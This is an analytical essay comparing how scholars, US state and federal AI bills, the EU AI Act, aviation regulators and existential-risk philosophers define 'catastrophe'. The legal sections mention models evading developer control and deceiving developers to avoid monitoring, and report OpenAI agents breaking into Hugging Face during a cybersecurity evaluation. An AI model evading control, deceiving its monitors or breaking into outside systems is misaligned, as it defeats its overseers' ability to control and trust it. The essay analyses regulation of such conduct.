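Scholars who study threats to the whole world usually set the threshold higher. In their introduction to a 2008 essay collection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They would count a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escaped it, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They leave the range between these figures vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off.

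Sunstein's figure lies inside that range. On a scale where each step multiplies the toll by ten, 300,000 deaths is almost exactly halfway between 10,000 and 10 million. But Bostrom and Ćirković also accept economic loss as a measure, which Sunstein does not, and they require the harm to be global. They class genocide as "local" in their diagram of risks, outside the global catastrophes, but include the Nazi genocides in their list of past global catastrophes.

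Other researchers set their thresholds as a share of the world's population. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues on the worst possible effects of climate change, defines a "global decimation" as the loss of at least 10 per cent of humanity within years or decades, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply. A global catastrophe involves the same disruption and the loss of 25 per cent, and human extinction is the highest tier. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

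| Definition | Minimum loss | People, at a world population of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein: catastrophic harm | "Hundreds of thousands" of deaths | 200,000, read literally |
| Bostrom and Ćirković: global catastrophe | Left vague | Between 10,000 and 10 million |
| Kemp and colleagues: global decimation | 10% of humanity | 830 million |
| Kemp and colleagues: global catastrophe | 25% of humanity | About 2.1 billion |

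The worst events of the twentieth century fall below the thresholds set as a share of the world's population. On common estimates, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Second World War each killed about 3 per cent of the people then alive. Bostrom and Ćirković count both as global catastrophes, but neither would meet Kemp and colleagues' definition of a "decimation".

These researchers have a good reason to use shares of the population, because they want to know whether societies could keep working and recover. That depends on how many people remain to grow food and run power stations, as well as how many have died. A share also keeps its meaning as the population grows. In 1800, when there were about a billion people, 300,000 deaths would have been 0.03 per cent of humanity, roughly eight times the share it would be today. Someone who thinks each death matters equally, however many other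 people are alive, has a reason to prefer the fixed count, because the same number of deaths is a smaller share of a larger population.

### 300,000 deaths in four populations

The table below applies one death toll to the world, two large countries and one small state. The last column gives the time it ordinarily takes for about that many people to die in each, which for Iceland is many years.

| Population | Size | Share killed | Equivalent in ordinary deaths |
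|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8.3 billion | 0.0036% (1 in 28,000) | Under 2 days |
| India | 1.48 billion | 0.02% (1 in 4,900) | About 11 days |
| United States | 350 million | 0.09% (1 in 1,200) | About 5 weeks |
| Iceland | 400,000 | 75% (3 in 4) | More than a century |

In India or the United States, 300,000 deaths would be a national tragedy. If they all happened in one city, they could destroy that city, but the rest of the country could still send doctors, soldiers and money. The same number of deaths in Iceland would leave about 100,000 survivors, with no one elsewhere in the country to help them. They would have to bury three times their own number while trying to run the hospitals, the fishing fleet and the government.

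### The case for a high threshold

A high threshold limits drastic measures to exceptionally large losses. Suppose a law lets the government ban a technology, or close every workplace in the country, when there is a credible threat of catastrophe. If catastrophe began at fifty deaths, this power would extend to airliners, ferries, football stadiums and many chemical plants. Officials would have to use it constantly or leave most of the law unenforced. If catastrophe began at hundreds of thousands of deaths, the power would cover only dangers such as severe pandemics and nuclear war.

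An example in Sunstein's 2024 article supports keeping the list of catastrophic hazards short, though he does not connect it with his earlier threshold. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards, cannot assign probabilities to any of them, and tries to eliminate them all at high cost. After paying to remove even one, it might have no money left for lesser hazards, including some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. The more hazards the law treats as catastrophic, the sooner a society runs into this problem.

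With a high threshold, ordinary safety law still protects people against smaller disasters. It applies to a plant that might kill 80,000 people, for example, and regulators can make it as strict as the expected deaths justify.

The argument for such a high threshold is strong for bans and lockdowns but much weaker for less burdensome measures. A company can write a safety plan or report an accident with little effort, and there is no obvious reason to require this only when 200,000 lives are at stake. Whether Sunstein's figure suits another rule therefore depends on what that rule requires once the threshold is met.

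### The destruction of a small nation

More than a dozen members of the United Nations have fewer than 200,000 people. A disaster could kill everyone in Tuvalu, Palau or Dominica without reaching Sunstein's threshold. From 1904, German colonial forces in what is now Namibia nearly destroyed the Herero, reducing their number from about 80,000 to about 15,000, according to a UN report of 1985. That loss of about 65,000 people is also below the threshold, and smaller than the toll of the chemical plant's worst accident.

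This problem is worse when a threshold is set as a share of the world's population. If everyone in Iceland died, the world would lose about 0.005 per cent of its population, and the threshold for the lowest tier in *Climate Endgame* is about 2,000 times that share.

A threshold set as a share of each country's population would cover the loss of a small nation but produce strange results elsewhere. At 10 per cent, about 1,000 deaths in Tuvalu would count as a catastrophe, but 100 million deaths in India would not. Legislators could avoid both problems by defining a catastrophe as an event that kills either hundreds of thousands of people anywhere or a large part of any nation or people.

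Judges in genocide cases already consider both absolute numbers and proportions. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part", without setting a number. In 2004, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the part must be substantial, and that its size matters both in absolute terms and relative to the whole group. They accepted the Muslims of Srebrenica, about 40,000 people, as a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims. Genocide requires intent, so its definition cannot simply be applied to accidents or epidemics, but the case shows that a court can apply a test that considers both number and proportion.

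Defenders of a fixed count can answer that it treats people equally, and 1,000 deaths in Tuvalu are indeed no worse for the victims and their families than 1,000 deaths in India. But when most of a nation dies, the survivors may also lose their language, their institutions and any realistic chance of rebuilding the country themselves.

Sunstein could try to cover this further loss with his other principle, which concerns irreversible harm. A nation's disappearance is irreversible in the ethical sense he describes, but irreversibility of that kind does not require officials to spend more. Tuvalu would therefore still lack the special precautions that the catastrophe principle could give a larger country.

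The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a broader complaint in his 2008 review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* for the London Review of Books. Sunstein spends a long chapter defending the United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, with a calculation that counts only American costs and benefits. He concedes that such a calculation may be morally inappropriate when one nation harms another, but Waldron still finds his treatment of how catastrophes fall on different people and nations "perfunctory or, at best, sporadic". The 2006 definition has a similar weakness, because it does not depend on who dies or who caused the danger.

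Climate change could also end a nation without causing any deaths. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, up to 280 people a year can move from Tuvalu to Australia. If rising seas drove everyone out of Tuvalu without killing anyone, the harm would fall below any threshold based on deaths, whether the law counted the number of deaths or the share of the population killed.

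## Statutes that set the threshold at tens of deaths or a billion dollars

Since 2025, three American states have passed laws under which a risk of 51 serious injuries and no deaths can count as "catastrophic". Sunstein's minimum of 200,000 deaths is about 4,000 times as high. All three laws regulate companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and their definitions come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

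SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so the definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers the framework has to address.

### California's definition, clause by clause

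The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence with several conditions, all of which must hold.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the legislature defined neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to matter to a decision. Neither word corresponds to a specific probability, so the definition sets a numerical threshold for how large the harm must be but only a general standard for how likely it must be.

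The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm, but need not be its only cause. Suppose a terrorist group has its own laboratory and chemist, and a model supplies the one step the chemist could not work out. The model may well have contributed materially, even though the group did most of the work. Because storage counts, a company must also consider the risk that someone steals a model from its servers.

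The harm must then reach one of two levels. The first is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The Act does not define "serious injury". On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators that September, describes this level as "more than 50 deaths", which makes the threshold sound higher than it is.

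The second level is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, which seems to include destroyed data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million worth of an airline's equipment and records, and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count under the Act. The Act has no rule for lost income, such as ticket sales the airline loses while its planes are grounded.

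All this harm must come from "a single incident", and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

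This list leaves out some large harms. If 60 patients died because a hospital relied on a model that miscalculated drug doses, the deaths would exceed the threshold but fall outside the list, because an honest error is not murder or assault. A cyberattack in which criminals direct the model at every step also seems to fall outside the list, because humans are supervising the model. The July 2025 draft would have covered that attack, since it included models that could "conduct or assist in" one.

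The Act also excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not create a catastrophic risk by doing so. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third is harm from the model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

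### The listed conduct is an additional condition

Some summaries treat the listed conduct as an alternative to the casualty figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four items joined by "or": fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage, expert-level help with a weapon, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, and evasion of control. On that reading, a model that helped someone make a nerve agent would pose a catastrophic risk even if the worst foreseeable result was two injuries.

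The text of the Act rules this out. The casualties or damage must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", followed by a list, so an event needs both the harm and the listed conduct. The two injuries do not meet the harm requirement, and the case of the 60 hospital patients does not meet the conduct requirement.

The Act's rules on "critical safety incidents" cover some of the same conduct without the threshold of 50. A developer must report any loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), that causes even one death or bodily injury. Even if no one is hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Reports are due within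 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

For large developers, the figure of 50 mainly determines what they must study and disclose. They must explain how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they use outside evaluators. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They must follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the Act gives no official the power to stop a release. A company may release a model that poses a catastrophic risk if its framework allows this and it makes the required disclosures.

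### How the figure came down to fifty

The California Legislature first tried to regulate these models with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which it passed that August. The bill used the term "critical harm", which meant "mass casualties" or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, at least $500 million of damage. It did not define "mass casualties" or set a number of victims. Critical harm also included other grave harms of comparable severity. Under the bill, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

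Newsom vetoed SB 1047, though he agreed that the state should not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a passage from his veto message the following July. In that passage, he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, but he did not object to the bill's harm threshold.

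SB 53, its successor, originally set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. By September 2025 the casualty figure had been lowered to 50. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections, such as dropping audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list does not include the lower casualty figure, which made the bill broader.

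New York made the same change after its law had passed. The New York State Senate's original text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced its main text, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

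The new version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition almost word for word, including "more than fifty people". It drops the prohibition on deployment and mainly requires plans, disclosures and reports. New York's reporting deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

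Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 million. The $1 million figure is probably a misprint for $1 billion, since legislators modelled the law on California's and New York's, and a $1 million threshold would cover a single house fire. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

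| Text | People harmed | Damage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No release at unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No deployment at unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Plans, disclosure and reports |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Plans, disclosure and reports |
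| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Plans, disclosure and reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | Probably more than $1 billion | The same, plus annual audits |

New York lowered the casualty figure when it dropped the prohibition. A lower threshold burdens companies less if it only requires them to write about a danger, and this may have made the new figure easier to accept. The explanation fits the dollar figure less well, because California doubled the amount of damage required between SB 1047 and SB 53 even though it made the consequences much lighter.

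SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation each year, but SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion property threshold. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $740 million in 2025 prices, so the law would gradually cover smaller losses. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

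### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal bill that uses California's threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as SB 53, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. It broadens the list of conduct, though. A model's help with a weapon counts even if it isn't "expert-level", as long as it isn't publicly available, and cyber weapons are added to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Adding cyber weapons would cover many of the attacks that California's list leaves out because a human is in charge.

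The bill would attach much stronger consequences to the figure. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as present or impending. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

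The very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk and still be lawful. The figure of 50 determines which harms count in this comparison, and the result depends on something close to expected loss. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the danger became imminent.

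The bill's incident rules have a lower threshold than California's. Loss of control of a model would be reportable even if it injured nobody, as would any unauthorised access to the model's weights.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September, and in November the bill was still one of several competing proposals in Congress. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the subjects of the three state laws.

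### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had shown members of Congress a draft bill called the AEGIS Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, the same scale of harm set in California. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

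The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for the order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue the order itself. No other federal body could suspend a model. Developers could pay the independent evaluators, who would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the department about an imminent risk. The draft would also override some state laws.

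The draft's list of dangers is shorter than California's. The reported terms omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model. Anthropic's policy paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists the three risks covered by the draft's blocking power and a fourth, the use of AI to automate AI research.

Several critics argued that the threshold was too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that the government could not use the power against a model that seemed likely to kill or seriously injure only a few people. It also noted that the list omits harms such as fraud.

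The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected further objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. One critic he quotes, Nathan Calvin, objected less to the number than to what else the government would have to prove. He said the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He added that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer from stopping the model, but would not be told to consider the harm from letting it run. States would also lose the power to suspend models. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does.

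Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said one possible reason for limiting the power to stop a model was that a president might use it to punish a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for this worry, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

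Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, did not remove companies' liability, and left the government's other tools in place. He also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that a national standard would be as strong as possible.

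He was right about where the figure came from. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it became law, and the numbers are identical. But SB 53 gives California no power to stop a model, so its use of 50 casualties does not show that the figure is a suitable condition for doing so. The FRONTIER Act is a closer precedent because it uses the same figure for emergency orders, and several of the draft's critics preferred the Act even so. The Act and the draft differ mainly in the dangers they list, whether a judge is needed and how much officials must prove.

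Cimino's assurance about other tools is also hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by any other federal body, although he did say that the draft would not replace national security powers or export controls. The FRONTIER Act would impose a similar limit by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz argued that without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the incident "would not trigger anything", though he thought any reasonable person would accept that OpenAI should have to report it.

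The laws differ on reporting. In California, a loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable as such, although the rule on deception might apply. The FRONTIER Act would probably require a report, because it drops the injury condition. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft requires one whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which describes the Hugging Face incident well.

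According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, none of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed involved more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials would not have to wait for such an incident to stop a model, since under both federal proposals the power depends on what a model might do. They could cite the break-in as evidence, but would also need grounds for finding that something far worse was imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to persuade a judge of this before anyone could stop the model.

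### Why one number can be both low and high

Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a duty to assess and disclose dangers. A company complying with SB 53 only has to consider what its models might foreseeably do, and one can easily imagine a chemical attack or a hospital computer failure that would harm 51 people. Raising the figure to 5,000 would save little work, because the tests for whether a model can help make a nerve agent are much the same however many people the agent might kill. Assessing a danger that turns out to be imaginary wastes some of the company's researchers' time.

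The same figure is high for a power to stop a model, because officials have to show that this particular model threatens more than 50 people, and soon. Suppose one unsupervised model is almost certain to attack a hospital network next week, and doctors expect 40 patients to die. Another has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 100. The expected loss is about 40 deaths from the first model and five from the second, but only the second model's potential harm exceeds the threshold.

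Other safety laws allow officials to intervene over far fewer deaths. Cimino compared the draft's court procedure with the one for urgent dangers at work. Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the government can ask a federal judge to stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause "death or serious physical harm" before ordinary enforcement can remove the danger. It can do this even if only one worker is at risk. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 787 in the United States after two battery failures that killed nobody.

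This may conflict less than it seems to with the case for Sunstein's high threshold, which was strongest for drastic measures such as bans and lockdowns. The kind of precaution he considers may close off a whole technology because of a possible worst case. A 45-day order against one model, on evidence of imminent danger, is much closer to grounding one type of aircraft.

Still, one reason not to copy the workplace rule exactly is the number of people exposed. A machine press endangers the few people who work near it, whereas hundreds of millions may use one AI model, and some of them will foreseeably come to harm in ways that involve it. If a foreseeable risk of one death were enough, officials could make a case against almost any popular model, and Bullock's worry about a vindictive president would become more serious. Legislators could address this by requiring stronger evidence or a quick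 hearing rather than 50 casualties.

### Serious incidents and systemic risks in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses separate definitions for harm that has happened and harm that might. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
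- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and some serious incidents involve no physical harm at all. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejected women could cause one.

The Act defines "systemic risk", its term for larger dangers, without a casualty figure. The risk must come from the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. As in the American laws, computing power helps identify which developers have duties. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵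 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses, without having to show that 50 people are in danger. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists four systemic risks for every developer to study. Three resemble risks on California's list, but SB 53 does not mention the fourth, harmful manipulation of people.

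Even a threshold of one death leaves doubt about what developers must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of OpenAI, which did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the programming language Ruby. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is legally uncertain. Under the EU's definition, a serious incident must have led to harm, so a model that escapes but is caught before it does harm may not count. On that point the EU's threshold could be higher than the FRONTIER Act's, even though its death threshold is one rather than 50.

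### Older uses of "catastrophic" for smaller events

The American statutes did not invent a small-scale meaning of "catastrophic". Aviation regulators have long used the word for the loss of a single aircraft. When a manufacturer asks for approval of a new airliner, it has to sort the possible failures of the aircraft's systems by severity, and each class has a maximum probability. The guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, has these upper classes:

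| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

A catastrophic failure on a business jet might kill eight people. Under FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, a failure that kills only the pilot can be catastrophic if the aircraft is also lost.

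The figure of one in a billion comes from a short calculation. Historical records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth were due to failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all the catastrophic failures of an aircraft together could have a probability of one in 10 million per hour. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 such possible failures and divided the allowance equally:

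(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Aviation guidance puts a number on the probability of harm but describes the harm itself in words ("multiple deaths"). California's SB 53 does nearly the reverse, putting a number on the harm and describing the probability in words ("foreseeable and material"). Aircraft engineers can work with numerical probabilities because they have decades of data on how often pumps, sensors and wires fail. AI developers have no comparable record of models helping to make weapons or escaping control.

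The British government uses "catastrophic" for larger events in its National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that could seriously affect the United Kingdom. The register rates the impact of each emergency from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on a reasonable worst case, and gives its likelihood separately. On the scale for deaths, level 5 requires more than 1,000, and 51 deaths would be level 3, "moderate". Officials also score economic losses and disruption to essential services, so an emergency can get a high overall rating with fewer deaths.

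Both of these systems use "catastrophic" for the top class of a scale, and the classes below it have their own names and consequences. SB 53 has a single class for all harms above its threshold. A chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people and an engineered pandemic that killed 51 million would both be catastrophic under the Act. A company may set higher tiers in its own framework, but the law does not require it to.

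## Definitions limited to threats to human survival

The narrowest definitions cover only threats to the survival of the human species. They would exclude an engineered pandemic that killed 51 million people, because more than 99 per cent of humanity would survive it, even though it would far exceed both SB 53's threshold and Sunstein's. Sunstein attributed one of these definitions to Richard Posner, citing page 6 of *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004).

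### Posner's catastrophes

Posner defines a catastrophe as an event that people believe to be very improbable, but that would do harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The economist Martin Weitzman quotes this definition in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It does not mention survival. Another of Posner's phrases, "utter overthrow or ruin", quoted in the New York Review of Books, comes closer to that idea but could also describe the fall of a single country.

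This wording would cause trouble in a statute. The definition requires low probability, so on a literal reading, a giant asteroid impact would no longer count as a catastrophe if astronomers discovered that it was certain to happen next year. The definition also requires sudden harm, which excludes most of what people fear from climate change. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Edward Parson (2007) reports that Posner thought gradual warming of up to 5.8°C by 2100 too small a danger to justify the cost of stopping it. Posner worried instead about abrupt changes, such as the loss of a major ice sheet.

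The restriction to survival comes mainly from Posner's choice of cases. According to Parson, Posner is concerned with risks that could, at worst, end advanced civilisation, all of humanity or all life on Earth. He excludes earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and biodiversity loss because they are not big enough, and machines that might attack or enslave people only because he thought they were decades of research away. That leaves asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

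The death tolls Posner gives for these dangers often fall short of extinction. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* describes a March 2005 talk about the book in which he discussed a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans and an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people. The plague would have killed about a third of Americans but only 1.5 per cent of the world's population at the time. *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), a summary by Resources for the Future, the think tank that hosted the talk, describes his catastrophes as threatening the whole global population "or very large parts of it".

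*Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) applies the term to even smaller disasters. Posner begins his analysis of "the catastrophic risk problem" with a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, which is close to Sunstein's minimum. Sunstein's summary therefore fits the worst cases in the book better than it fits Posner's general use of "catastrophic". A threshold limited to human survival requires a stricter definition.

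### Extinction and the loss of humanity's potential

Philosophers who study these dangers usually call them existential risks. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the best-known definition. It covers any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

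Bostrom divides the possible outcomes into four classes:

- In human extinction, nobody survives.
- In permanent stagnation, people survive but never develop anything close to the most advanced technology that is possible.
- In flawed realisation, they develop it, but the society they build with it is dismal and beyond repair.
- In subsequent ruination, they reach a good position and then lose it for ever.

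In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the rival definitions and finds that even extinction is hard to define. Humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without anything terrible happening, if our descendants slowly evolved into a new species. She settles on the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

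Greaves thinks this concept is useful but too narrow. For example, it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship and a nuclear war whose survivors live by subsistence farming forever. To include them, one could define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. But this definition could also cover trivial acts. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change who meets whom and which children are born, and a descendant of one of those children may become a world dictator. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe, which Greaves finds a little strange, though perhaps harmless.

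One way round this is to use expected value, meaning the average of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)).

Here E is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is its expected value given the event, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α determines how much of the future has to be lost. Greaves says 90 per cent would work, but 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

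Suppose the future is worth 100 units as things stand and nothing if humanity dies out. A dictator takes over the world. There is an 80 per cent chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 5 units, and a 20 per cent chance that it soon falls and the future is worth 100 again. The expected value is now

(0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 100) = 24 units.

The loss is 76 units, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent.

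The formula also needs a rule about whose probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that most people expect to overthrow, although its leaders have secretly used AI to make it permanent. When people find out, they sharply lower their estimate of the future's value. She would prefer to call the takeover the catastrophe, rather than the discovery, so she favours versions of the formula that count only the losses an event causes, not those it reveals. She also suggests that a definition based on lost potential, like Bostrom's, is equivalent in theory to one based on expected value, once "potential" is properly understood.

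### A plague and a tyranny

Two invented cases show how far these definitions differ. In one, a plague kills 99 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people within a year. The 83 million survivors, about the population of Germany, are scattered across every continent. In the other, a regime takes over the world and kills 10,000 opponents. Nobody can ever remove it, and most people who live afterwards are miserable.

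| Definition | Plague that kills 99% | Permanent tyranny that kills 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein (2006) | Covered | Not covered |
| Posner | Covered | Unclear |
| Premature extinction only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bostrom (2013) | Covered only if humanity never recovers | Covered |
| Greaves, expected value | Covered if lasting collapse is likely enough | Covered if the regime is likely enough to last |

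A definition limited to extinction has the clearest boundary, but it excludes a plague that kills 8.2 billion people and leaves some survivors. Under Bostrom's definition, whether the plague is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors' descendants do. If they rebuild cities and universities a thousand years later, it was not one. An official who has to decide whether a duty applies cannot wait that long to classify the event.

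The tyranny raises a different difficulty, because someone has to decide which futures are "desirable". *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, describes an influential approach that values a technologically advanced future above all and treats failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. According to this critique, preventing this failure then becomes an overwhelming moral duty that may justify exceptional actions. If a statute gave a government special powers to protect humanity's potential, the government could use them against a political movement that it thought would hold back technology. Greaves's formula has a related problem because it measures events against extinction. It picks out terrible events only if extinction is itself terrible, and she notes that some philosophers doubt this.

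### The US Act of 2022

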